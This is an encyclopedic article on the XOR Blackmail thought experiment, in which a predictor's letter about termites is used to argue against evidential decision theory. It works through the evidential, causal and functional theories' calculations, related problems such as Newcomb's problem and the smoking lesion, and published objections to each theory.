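# XOR Blackmail: The Predictor's Letter and Evidential Decision Theory

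## The letter, the three theories and the origin of the problem

XOR blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. A homeowner receives a letter from someone who can predict her behaviour, and must decide whether to pay him $1,000. Philosophers know the case chiefly as an objection to evidential decision theory, one of the two leading accounts of rational choice, whose followers pay. Followers of its main rival, causal decision theory, refuse, as do followers of functional decision theory, a newer theory, one of whose authors helped devise the case.

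### The letter

Soares and Levinstein (2017) tell roughly this story in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000 in damage. She does not know whether the rumour is true, but a predictor does. He is greedy, has a strong reputation for honesty, and predicts people's behaviour accurately. He drafts a letter about a payment of $1,000 and works out whether the homeowner would pay if she received it. He sends it in only two cases: when the house has no termites and she would pay, and when the house has termites and she would not. The letter sets out this rule in full, and since the predictor is honest, the homeowner can believe it. She receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

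The "XOR" in the name is the logician's "exclusive or". It joins two statements into one that is true when exactly one of the two is true, and false otherwise. Here the statements are "the house has termites" and "the homeowner would pay on receiving the letter", and the predictor sends the letter when exactly one of them is true. A payer is a homeowner who would pay on receiving the letter, and a refuser is one who would not. A homeowner is one or the other before any letter comes, and even if none ever does, because the prediction concerns what she would do on receiving it. Either kind of homeowner may or may not have termites, so there are four combinations.

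| House | Homeowner | Does the letter arrive? | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites | Payer | No | $1,000,000 |
| Termites | Refuser | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Payer | Yes | $1,000 |
| No termites | Refuser | No | Nothing |

A payer therefore gets the letter only when her house has no termites, and a refuser gets it only when hers does. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) observe in *Functional Decision Theory* that the letter is always good news for the payer and always bad news for the refuser.

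Nate Soares describes the same pattern in terms of possible worlds in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an unnamed correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation he then directed. There are four combinations, since the letter may or may not come and the termites may or may not be there. An accurate predictor rules out two of them. If the homeowner is a refuser, the remaining worlds are "letter and termites" and "no letter and no termites". If she is a payer, they are "letter and no termites" and "no letter and termites". Her disposition determines which pair remains, but each pair has one world with termites and one without, and she does not control which of the two she is in.

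The predictor did not put the termites in the house and cannot remove them, and the homeowner's $1,000 buys her nothing, not even an inspection. In the table, a payer and a refuser with the same house both lose $1,000,000 if it has termites, and the payer is $1,000 worse off if it does not. But a homeowner who has received the letter knows she is in one of the two rows in which it arrives. In those rows, the payer loses $1,000 and the refuser loses $1,000,000. Much of the dispute over the case is about which comparison should guide her.

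Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that the predictor never makes a mistake, but the problem does not require this. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares says that the problem works just as well with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and that 51% would probably be enough if the termites cost sufficiently more than the payment.

### Three theories and Newcomb's problem

On all three theories, a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each act open to her, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She then chooses the act with the highest total. The theories differ over which probabilities she should use.

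Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news if she learned she had done it. She evaluates each act using the probabilities she would have given that news, so she counts everything the act is evidence for, whether or not the act causes it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. When evaluating an act, she doesn't change the probability of anything the act cannot influence.

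Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the best output for her decision procedure, counting everything that depends on that output, including accurate predictions of it. FDT's proponents think of a decision procedure as something like a computer program, which can run in more than one place. One copy runs in the agent's head, and if a predictor has modelled her well enough, something close to a second copy has run in his.

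Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, relate the three theories by dividing the facts into those downstream of an act, which the act influences, and those upstream of it, which it does not. A follower of EDT lets her act change her estimate of the upstream facts, because the act is evidence about them, whereas a follower of CDT leaves that estimate unchanged. A follower of FDT calculates as a follower of CDT does, but she divides the facts into those upstream and downstream of her decision procedure instead of her physical act, and she uses a broader notion of influence than the causal one. A prediction made yesterday is upstream of today's act but can be downstream of the procedure that produces that act.

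The difference shows in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which has been the standard test case since. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that the agent would take only that box. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. When the agent chooses, the predictor has left and the opaque box is already full or empty.

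An agent who follows EDT takes one box. If she learned that she had taken only the opaque box, she would be 99% sure that it was full, so she assigns that choice an expected value of $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both, she would be 99% sure that the opaque box was empty, so she assigns taking both an expected value of $11,000. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes. Nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box, so she gives the same probability to its being full whichever choice she is considering. Whatever that probability is, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one. Agents who follow CDT usually get $1,000, and defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has set up a game that rewards irrationality.

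An agent who follows FDT also takes one box, but for a different reason than one who follows EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both are adding 6288 and 1048, it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different total while the other stays the same. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it holds between two things when both depend on the output of the same function. So when the agent imagines her decision procedure producing "take both", she also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and that the box is empty.

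FDT agrees with EDT rather than CDT in Newcomb's problem, but with CDT rather than EDT about the termite letter. Both problems involve a predictor, whose forecast determines whether there is a million dollars in the box in Newcomb's problem, but only whether a letter arrives in the termite case.

The letter is useful to critics of EDT because EDT is the only one of the three theories that recommends paying. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Newcomb's problem is weak evidence against EDT, partly because philosophers still disagree about the right answer and partly because followers of FDT also take one box, but without the reasoning that critics of EDT find objectionable. A critic would do better with a case in which EDT leads to a plainly worse choice and its rivals do not. Whether the letter is such a case depends on whether one thinks paying is the worse choice.

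### From a stock-trading program to termites

The first version of the case, in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), was called "Evidential Blackmail" and was about a machine rather than a homeowner. MIRI released this technical report on 16 December 2014 (MIRI, *New report*, 2014). It was about what a theory of good decisions would have to look like for designers of very capable AI systems to rely on it. An extended version followed a paper accepted for a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence, and later authors usually date the case to 2015.

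In this version, an AI system has grown rich by trading on the stock market. There are rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. The system puts the chance of a scandal that would force a resignation at 0.4%, and expects to lose $150 million if there is one. An AI researcher, renowned for honesty, can predict what the system will do from its source code. The researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal, then predicts whether the system would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would not pay. The message explains this arrangement and asks for the $100 million.

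A system built to follow EDT pays. Once the message has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal and the loss will be $100 million, while refusing is evidence that there is a scandal and the loss will be $150 million. Across all cases, however, a system disposed to pay loses far more on average than one disposed to refuse. It receives the message and loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and it receives no message and loses $150 million in the other 0.4%, for an average loss of $100.2 million. A system disposed to refuse loses $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal and nothing in the rest, for an average loss of $600,000.

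The two 2017 papers moved the story to the house with termites. The logic is the same, but the payment demanded in the letter drops from two thirds of the threatened loss to a thousandth of it, which makes paying look far more tempting. The papers also omit the source code, so the reader has to take the predictor's accuracy on trust, and they no longer give the rumour a probability.

Soares and Levinstein presented their paper at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017. They used the letter to illustrate the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 complaint that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news". By this he meant choosing an act because it indicates a good state of affairs, though the act does nothing to bring that state about. Earlier critics had usually made the point with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking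 and cancer. Soares and Levinstein preferred the letter because the smoking lesion requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires, and because the "tickle defence" does not work against the letter. That defence holds that an agent who knows her own motives gets no further evidence from her act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, and Soares used the termite version again in *Functional Decision Theory*, which came out that October. According to *New paper*, MIRI's accompanying announcement, they had drafted this paper first, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* grew out of material they had removed from early drafts.

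Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended another round of major revisions, but that the editors rejected it. He objected mainly to FDT itself, in particular to how little Yudkowsky and Soares had said about supposing that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one. Someone who shares his objections can still think that the letter is a problem for EDT.

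*Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in revised form in the *Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020, with the authors in the opposite order (Levinstein and Soares 2020). The 2017 abstract had described the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT as "fatal", but the published abstract omits that word. Levinstein still held in 2024, writing with Isaacs, that XOR Blackmail supports Lewis's charge against EDT, although they think an example of their own, which needs no exotic predictor, supports it more strongly.

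The problem is usually called "XOR Blackmail", though "termite dilemma" is also used. Yudkowsky has objected to the usual name, saying that the case is not what people normally mean by blackmail. His objection is reasonable, since an ordinary blackmailer threatens harm unless the victim pays, and this predictor makes no threat.

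## Why evidential decision theory pays

### The calculation

In Soares and Levinstein's notation, slightly simplified, the value of an act a under EDT is

U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

The sum is over the possible states s. The utility of doing a in state s is u(a, s), and P(s | a) is the conditional probability an agent would assign to s on learning that she had done a. She also conditions on anything she has already observed.

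The homeowner has seen the letter, and the two relevant states are termites and no termites. Suppose first that the predictor never errs. Then P(termites | letter, pay) is 0, so paying is worth −$1,000, while P(termites | letter, refuse) is 1, so refusing is worth −$1,000,000. She pays whether the rumour had led her to put the chance of termites at 1% or at 60%, because the letter and her act together show whether the house has them.

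Paying looks worse across a whole population. Suppose the predictor tries his scheme on 10,000 homeowners, 1% of whom have termites. If all of them would pay, he writes to the 9,900 with sound houses, and they pay him $9.9 million. The 100 with termites get no letter and lose $100 million between them, so the average loss per homeowner is $10,990. If all of them would refuse, he writes only to the 100 with termites. They lose the same $100 million and nobody else loses anything, so the average loss is $10,000.

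| | All payers | All refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 9,900 | 100 |
| Average loss among those who get a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among all 10,000 | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Because the homeowner has a letter, a follower of EDT compares the losses of people with letters. Among them, those who pay lose $999,000 less than those who don't. Across all 10,000 homeowners, however, paying is worse by $990 on average.

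The formula gives both answers, depending on when the homeowner applies it. *XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023), a set of lecture notes, works through a version with a 10% chance of termites, which would cost her 100, and a demand for 10. Before she knows whether a letter has come, her expected loss is 19 if she is a payer and 10 if she is a refuser. Once she conditions on the letter, paying costs her only 10, whereas refusing means a loss of 100, because a refuser who gets a letter must have termites.

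### A predictor who makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares leave replacing their infallible predictor with a fallible one to the reader as "a trivial exercise". In the version worked here, the chance of termites is still 1% and the predictor still knows for certain whether they are there, but he forecasts the homeowner's response correctly only 99% of the time, whatever her response and whether or not she has termites.

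A payer with termites now gets a letter if he wrongly takes her for a refuser, which has a probability of 0.01. A payer without termites gets one if he forecasts correctly, which has a probability of 0.99. Bayes' rule gives the probability of termites for a payer with a letter by dividing the probability of "termites and letter" by the total probability of a letter:

(0.01 × 0.01) ÷ (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01%

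For a refuser the chances of getting a letter are the other way round, 0.99 with termites and 0.01 without:

(0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.5, or 50%

The second figure is not higher, despite the predictor's accuracy, because he misjudges 1% of the refusers without termites, who far outnumber those with them. Out of 10,000 refusers, 99 of the 100 with termites get letters, and so do 99 of the 9,900 without. A refuser with a letter therefore has an even chance of termites and an expected loss of $500,000. A payer with a letter expects to lose about $1,102, made up of the $1,000 payment and a small remaining risk of termites, so a follower of EDT still pays.

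How bad would the predictor have to be before she stopped? Paying costs $1,000 and termites cost $1,000,000, so she pays as long as refusing makes termites more probable than paying does by at least one part in a thousand. If q is the predictor's accuracy, the two probabilities are

payer: 0.01(1 − q) ÷ [0.01(1 − q) + 0.99q]

refuser: 0.01q ÷ [0.01q + 0.99(1 − q)]

At q = 0.5 the predictor is guessing, so the letter provides no information about termites, and their probability is 1% whether the homeowner pays or refuses. The two probabilities diverge as q rises. They differ by 0.001 when q is about 0.513, with termites about 1.05% likely for a refuser and 0.95% likely for a payer. A follower of EDT therefore doesn't pay if the predictor's accuracy is below about 51.3%. Soares suggested that 51% might be enough, which is slightly too low with these figures, but the threshold depends on the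 prior. It would be 50.05% if the homeowner had initially thought termites 50% likely.

### Managing the news

David Lewis complained that EDT recommends managing the news. His complaint concerns P(s | a), which lets an act change the agent's estimate of facts the act cannot influence, such as whether a house has termites. The homeowner's probability of termites is 1 conditional on refusing and 0 conditional on paying, and this difference accounts for the whole advantage of paying. Soares and Levinstein call the correlation spurious because people get termites equally often however willing they are to pay such a predictor. Lewis also charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", a reference to the bird's supposed habit of burying its head to hide from danger.

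Isaacs and Levinstein do not think the formula alone proves Lewis right. Someone who wants to know how well off she would be if she paid has reason to look only at the worlds in which she pays, and there are no termites in the worlds where she has the letter and pays. They therefore call for a case in which EDT plainly chooses badly.

The predictor's income is the critics' best evidence that the letter is such a case. He collects $9.9 million from 10,000 payers and nothing from 10,000 refusers, though each group has 100 infested houses. *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky's short statement of the problem, points out that the predictor doesn't need to lie, because the homeowner's payment makes the letter true. The predictor therefore keeps his reputation and can write again about the next rumour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who can predict a follower of EDT can extract money from her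 with "cleverly-crafted items of good news".

All of this money comes from people whose houses are sound, so the scheme earns most when the rumoured disaster is unlikely. Soares and Fallenstein had noticed the same thing in their stock-trading version.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Defenders of EDT faced the charge of managing the news long before XOR Blackmail, in the smoking lesion problem. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. An agent who does not know whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. If her choice would reveal for certain whether she has the lesion, EDT's formula gives smoking a value of $11,000 and refraining a value of $990,000,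 the same figures as for taking two boxes and one box in Newcomb's problem. So she gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid learning that she has the lesion, even though refraining cannot change whether she has it.

The philosopher Ellery Eells answered in the early 1980s with the tickle defence. The lesion can influence her choice only through her desires, and she can notice those before she chooses. The "tickle" is the pull she feels towards a cigarette. Once she has noticed it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Among people who feel the tickle, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than abstainers, so P(lesion | tickle, smoke) equals P(lesion | tickle, refrain). In statistical terms, the tickle "screens off" the act from the lesion. Smoking is then no longer evidence that she has the lesion, so she smokes.

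Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede that EDT's defenders are right about the smoking lesion problem. They add that the usual version is unfair to EDT, because in a population where everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the defence also works in Newcomb's problem, where it would lead a follower of EDT to take both boxes. Critics have used models of how people deliberate to argue that it does not. Huttegger replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that, on an adequate understanding of deliberation, it does work for some deliberative processes, though he calls his proposal modest. Khan (2023) extends Huttegger's framework in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*.

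Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the defence does not help against the letter, since a follower of EDT pays even with perfect self-knowledge. The lesion causes both the desire and the cancer, so an agent who knows her desire has already learned whatever it indicates about the cancer. Termites, by contrast, do not influence what the homeowner wants, and before the letter comes, she could learn nothing about her house from knowing whether she is a payer. The correlation appears only with the letter, because the predictor decides whether to send it by looking at both her response and her house. Even if she knows all her motives, she still learns from the letter that exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she will pay. Paying therefore still implies that she has no termites, and refusing implies that she does.

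*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a paper on decision problems that might defeat advanced AI systems, argues that the defence cannot save EDT when the correlation is perfect. It adapts the smoking lesion problem to match XOR Blackmail. An honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she does not have it and will not smoke. Introspection no longer helps her, because the predictor's statement links the lesion to what she will do, whatever she feels beforehand.

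The tickle defence has some force against a fallible predictor who forecasts solely from a motive the homeowner can detect in herself. If she knows the motive, she knows what he forecast, and from that and the letter she can work out whether she has termites before she decides anything. Her act then adds no evidence, so EDT recommends keeping the $1,000. The defence has no force against a predictor who foresees the act itself, as the perfect predictor in the published problem does.

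### Ratification

Richard Jeffrey, whose work gave EDT its standard form, proposed a different repair in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He required a choice to be ratifiable, meaning it must still look best to the agent once she is sure she will make it. To test an act, she supposes she has settled on it, adopts the beliefs she would then have, and asks whether she would do better to switch at the last moment.

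In the smoking lesion problem, suppose an agent has decided to refrain. If the lesion influences what people decide, her decision is good evidence that she does not have it, and changing her mind at the last minute would not alter that evidence. She would then expect to gain $1,000 by smoking, so refraining fails the test. If she has decided to smoke, she has evidence that she has the lesion, but backing out would not make the lesion any less likely and would cost her the $1,000, so smoking passes the test.

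Now suppose that the homeowner is sure she will pay, and therefore sure that she has no termites. She still has reason not to keep the money, because the letter's sender foresees what she actually does, including last-minute changes. If she imagines refusing after all, she has to imagine that he foresaw the refusal and wrote because she has termites. Paying still looks better by $999,000, so it passes the test. Refusing fails it, because a homeowner who is nearly certain that she will refuse, and so nearly certain that she has termites, would still find it much better news to learn that she had paid. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, a follower of EDT pays "even if she knows she is going to pay up". *Achilles Heels* reaches the same conclusion about its rebuilt smoking lesion, in which an agent who knows that she will not smoke still ratifies that decision.

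Isaacs and Levinstein distrust ratification for a more general reason, which is that in some problems no act passes the test.

### Giving paying a probability of zero

Yudkowsky and Soares find that a follower of EDT refuses only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero. The probability of termites given that she pays is then undefined, since nobody can condition on an event of probability zero. Their version of the formula leaves out acts with zero probability, so refusing is the only act left. If she thinks there is even one chance in a billion that she will pay, she can still condition on paying and conclude that she would have no termites, so she pays.

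But this rescue would work equally well for a bad choice. Someone certain that she will take $1 instead of $100 cannot evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1. EDT's defenders usually reply that nobody is that certain, because a cosmic ray could always strike her brain and change her choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the cosmic ray problem. An agent must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her, and she would be $900 down after the check-up, so she takes the $1. If she had instead expected to take the $100, taking the $1 would have been the sign of a ray, and she would have taken the $100.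 Her choice depends on what she expects of herself, even though the money on offer is the same. Soares and Fallenstein trace the fault to conditioning, which brings in facts about what might lead her to take the $100, when the question is what would happen if she took it.

Someone could still arrange for the homeowner to be certain that she will refuse, but that person would first have to work out by some means other than EDT that refusing is right. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this complaint to the philosopher James M. Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* They say EDT has no good claim to be the correct theory of rational choice if its followers do well only when someone else has found the best act and trained them to believe they will choose it. Joyce himself holds that people who are still deliberating are free to believe what they want about their own acts. A homeowner who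 is still deliberating may therefore give paying some small probability, and if she follows EDT, she will pay.

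## Why causal and functional decision theory refuse

### Setting an act and learning of it

In EDT's formula, the homeowner weights each state by P(s | a), the probability she would give it on learning that she had done a. Soares and Levinstein write CDT's formula in the same way, except for that one term:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting a variable rather than finding out its value. A fall in a barometer's reading is a reason to expect a storm, but not if someone pushed the needle down with a finger.

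To use the operator, an agent needs a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each relevant variable and arrows from causes to effects. She sets the node for her act to "pay", recalculates every variable she can reach by following the arrows from it, and leaves the others unchanged. This removes any correlation between her act and its causes from the calculation.

Soares and Levinstein's graph for the letter has one node for the infestation and another for what the homeowner is disposed to do if a letter comes. Both influence whether the predictor sends the letter. Her disposition and the letter influence her act, and her act and the infestation together determine what she loses. No path of arrows leads from her act to the infestation, so the probability of termites is the same under do(pay) as under do(refuse), even though learning that she had paid would lower it.

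If p is that probability, the two acts are worth

pay: −$1,001,000 × p − $1,000 × (1 − p) = −$1,000,000 × p − $1,000

refuse: −$1,000,000 × p

Refusing is better by $1,000, whatever p is.

### Bad news for the refuser

In the version of the CDT formula that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent updates on her observations as well as intervening on her act, so p is the probability of termites given the letter. How much the letter changes her estimate depends on how likely she thought she was to refuse. Suppose the predictor is infallible and she initially put the chance of termites at 1%. If she thought she was equally likely to pay or refuse, the chance would stay at 1%. If she had been 99% sure she would refuse, it would rise to 50%, and if she had been certain, to 100%.

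A CDT agent will refuse, as anyone who can follow the calculation above knows in advance. She can therefore infer from the letter that she has termites. She still keeps her $1,000, because she expects to lose $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,001,000 if she pays.

Followers of CDT do not always settle on a choice so easily. Soares and Levinstein took their title from Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death, a perfect predictor, tells a traveller that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already chosen the city where he foresees she will be. If she follows CDT, Aleppo looks better to her the surer she is that she will stay, but once she leans towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better. The homeowner who receives the letter does not waver in this way, because the $1,000 advantage of refusing does not depend on p, which rises as she becomes surer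 that she will refuse.

### Intervening on the procedure

FDT's formula looks almost the same:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

Here FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on her probabilities P and her graph G. She imagines her reasoning reaching a different conclusion, whereas a follower of CDT imagines only her action being different. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The graph must now show subjunctive dependence as well as causal dependence.

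Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not enough for either kind of dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

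A predictor's forecast can depend on the agent's decision procedure even if he does not simulate her. Soares and Levinstein allow that Death might just look up the traveller's whereabouts in an appointment book. If the book is reliable, its contents still depend on what she decides. They contrast this with a predictor who bases his forecasts on eye colour. His forecasts may usually come true, but they do not depend on anyone's reasoning, so a follower of FDT facing him in Newcomb's problem would take both boxes.

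In the termite case, the homeowner's procedure influences her act and the predictor's decision to write, but not whether the house has termites. If the procedure's output were "pay" instead of "refuse", she would get the letter when her house was sound instead of when it was infested, but the condition of the house would be the same.

Unlike a follower of CDT, a follower of FDT does not update on the letter. She also uses it to determine which node to intervene on. When a letter has come, she sets the output her procedure gives in that case and leaves its output for the no-letter case unchanged. She evaluates the output she sets using the beliefs she held before the letter came, which makes her "updateless". FDT's predecessor, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, did condition on observations, and MIRI now calls that a mistake.

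### The equations and a small overcharge

In the 2017 workshop version of their paper, Soares and Levinstein argued that FDT refuses because refusing is better whether or not there are termites. With termites, a payer would be "out a million and a thousand dollars" and a refuser only a million. Without them, a payer would lose $1,000 and a refuser nothing.

The manuscript they prepared for the *Journal of Philosophy* adds equations. Soares and Levinstein start from four states, since the letter may or may not come and the termites may or may not be there. They then merge the states that differ only in whether a letter comes, and get

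U(pay) = −$1,001,000 × P(termites) − $1,000 × P(no termites)

U(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × P(termites)

These are the sums that a follower of CDT would do, and they overcharge the payer. An infallible predictor never writes to a payer who has termites, so she has no occasion to pay and loses $1,000,000, not $1,001,000. If the first equation counts only payments that she really makes, it becomes

U(pay) = −$1,000,000 × P(termites) − $1,000 × P(no termites)

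Refusing is then better by $1,000 × P(no termites). With a 1% chance of termites, that is $990, the same as the difference in average loss between 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers. Paying and refusing tie only if the homeowner was certain of termites from the start, because a payer would then never receive the letter.

The overcharge comes from the term u(a, s), which is calculated as if the agent performs act a in every state s, even those where nobody has asked her for money. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by calculating the payoff from a graph in which whether the letter arrives determines which of the procedure's outputs controls the act.

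### Choosing which worlds are possible

Soares makes the same argument without graphs in the exchange MIRI published. He argues that the homeowner's decision determines which of the two pairs of worlds is consistent and which is contradictory, and that she is deciding whether to pay $1,000 to have the letter come only when her house is sound.

An agent who follows functional decision theory compares all the outcomes of paying with all the outcomes of refusing, including those in which no letter comes, and prefers the outcomes of refusing. Soares holds that she should reason this way even after the letter arrives, and should not tell herself "if I pay I will have no termites", because that is false.

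Many readers will object that Soares asks the homeowner to give weight to worlds in which no letter has come, though she knows that one has. But she can refuse without doing this, as a follower of CDT does while taking full account of the letter.

### What would have happened if she had paid

Suppose a refuser has termites and has received the letter. An infallible predictor does not send the letter to a payer with termites, so if she imagines having paid, she must also imagine that she got no letter, that she has no termites, or that the predictor made a mistake. Under each theory, she imagines a different one of these three changes.

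| Theory | The letter | The house | The predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Comes | No termites | Right |
| CDT | Comes | Termites | Wrong |
| FDT | Does not come | Termites | Right |

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast how followers of CDT and FDT reason about paying. A follower of CDT reasons that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would also have lost the money. A follower of FDT reasons that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and would not have sent the letter.

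"Cheating Death in Damascus" criticises CDT for treating the prediction as independent of the agent's choice, even though the predictor in the story cannot err. This does no harm in XOR Blackmail, but the paper argues that it is ruinous in Death in Damascus, where Death predicts which city a traveller will choose and waits for her there. Someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot foresee how it will land, so letting it choose her city would give her a 50% chance of living. If she follows CDT, she turns it down, because she assumes that Death's location is unrelated to her choice and concludes that she already has at least an even chance without the coin.

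Schwarz defends the ordinary way of answering such questions. In a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes and a fallible predictor, he says, someone looking at an empty box should say that if she took only that box, she would get nothing. By the same standard, if a homeowner with termites had paid, she would only have been $1,000 poorer. He concedes, crediting the philosopher Terry Horgan, that when a predictor is highly reliable, people can also interpret the question in a way that lets the past vary with the choice. The case against paying does not depend on which answer is right, since the termites are still there on both.

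### A threat that payment would avert

CDT and FDT recommend different actions when paying would benefit the victim. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with the mechanical blackmail problem, which they take from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Even he cannot stop the program once it is running. He doesn't want to expose himself, so he starts it only if he predicts that she would pay, and he predicts perfectly. The program sends her a letter when it starts, and she has just received it.

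Followers of EDT and CDT both pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A follower of CDT can consistently pay here and refuse in the termite case, because paying here stops the program, whereas the homeowner's payment has no effect on her house. Yet the follower of CDT would have paid for a way to commit herself beforehand to refusing, since nobody would then have blackmailed her.

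A follower of FDT refuses. If her procedure's output on receiving the letter were "pay", the blackmailer would target her and she would lose $1,000. If it were "refuse", he would leave her alone. She reasons the same way if the blackmailer sometimes errs. If he mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs her $900 on average, which is less than $1,000, so she refuses even when she has the letter and is about to lose $1,000,000. She would start paying at an error rate of 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say she pays at a rate of 0.011%, but this must be a slip, perhaps for 0.11%, since the average loss at 0.011% is only $110.

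Schwarz finds this kind of refusal "insane". In his own blackmail case, the victim can escape ruin by paying $1, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain she will never face anything like it again. He argues that it doesn't matter that a refuser would probably have escaped blackmail, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. If he wanted to build an agent that blackmailers would avoid, he would make a follower of CDT vengeful enough to prefer ruin to paying.

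His complaint doesn't apply to refusing in the termite case, because the homeowner gives up nothing by keeping her money. The termite letter may be a reason to reject EDT, but it can't decide between CDT and FDT, since both recommend refusing. That choice has to rest on other grounds, such as whether to pay the mechanical blackmailer.

### Supposing that a function has a different output

Schwarz has a more technical objection to FDT that applies to every problem the theory addresses. A mathematical function has only one output for a given input. If the homeowner's procedure refuses, it is mathematically impossible for it to output "pay", yet FDT requires her to work out what would be the case if it did. MIRI compares this to asking how the world would look if a different number were the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}.

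Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, Schwarz notes, but they then accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, "if the procedure's output were 'pay', there would still be termites" and "if the procedure's output were 'pay', there would be no termites" are both true. FDT would then give the homeowner no definite advice.

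Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by requiring the agent to have the graph of dependencies before she starts. They admit that nobody yet knows how to derive such a graph from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The gap is serious for a general theory of choice, but it matters much less for the termite letter. The verdict there requires only one fact from the graph, which is that termites do not depend on the homeowner's reasoning, and nobody in the dispute denies that.

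Schwarz also asks why FDT needs the impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays in this problem, which is false of a refuser but not impossible. His substitute gives the same result as FDT when applied to the letter. If a homeowner with termites had been a payer, she would have received no letter but would still have had termites.

Another of his complaints is that FDT sometimes assesses an act by looking only at scenarios in which the agent does not perform it. The termite letter partly fits this description, because a payer with termites never gets a chance to pay. The manuscript's equations leave this out. The oddity goes away if FDT evaluates policies, since someone can have the policy "pay if the letter comes" without ever paying. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, and use acts only because the difference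 does not affect the problems in their paper.

### An agent that learns causes by experiment

Like FDT, CDT depends on a graph. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this less of a problem for CDT, because Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. But a good enough predictor can make those experiments unreliable.

Suppose a machine repeatedly faces a case like the letter. Each time there is a 1% chance of a disaster, and the predictor asks for half of what the disaster would cost. The machine predicts its own behaviour by logical induction, which MIRI describes as a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures. To find out what its acts cause, it occasionally tries one it would not otherwise have chosen, and judges each act only by what happened in those trials. This resembles a randomised trial in medicine, which is supposed to remove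 correlation between a treatment and the patient's earlier condition.

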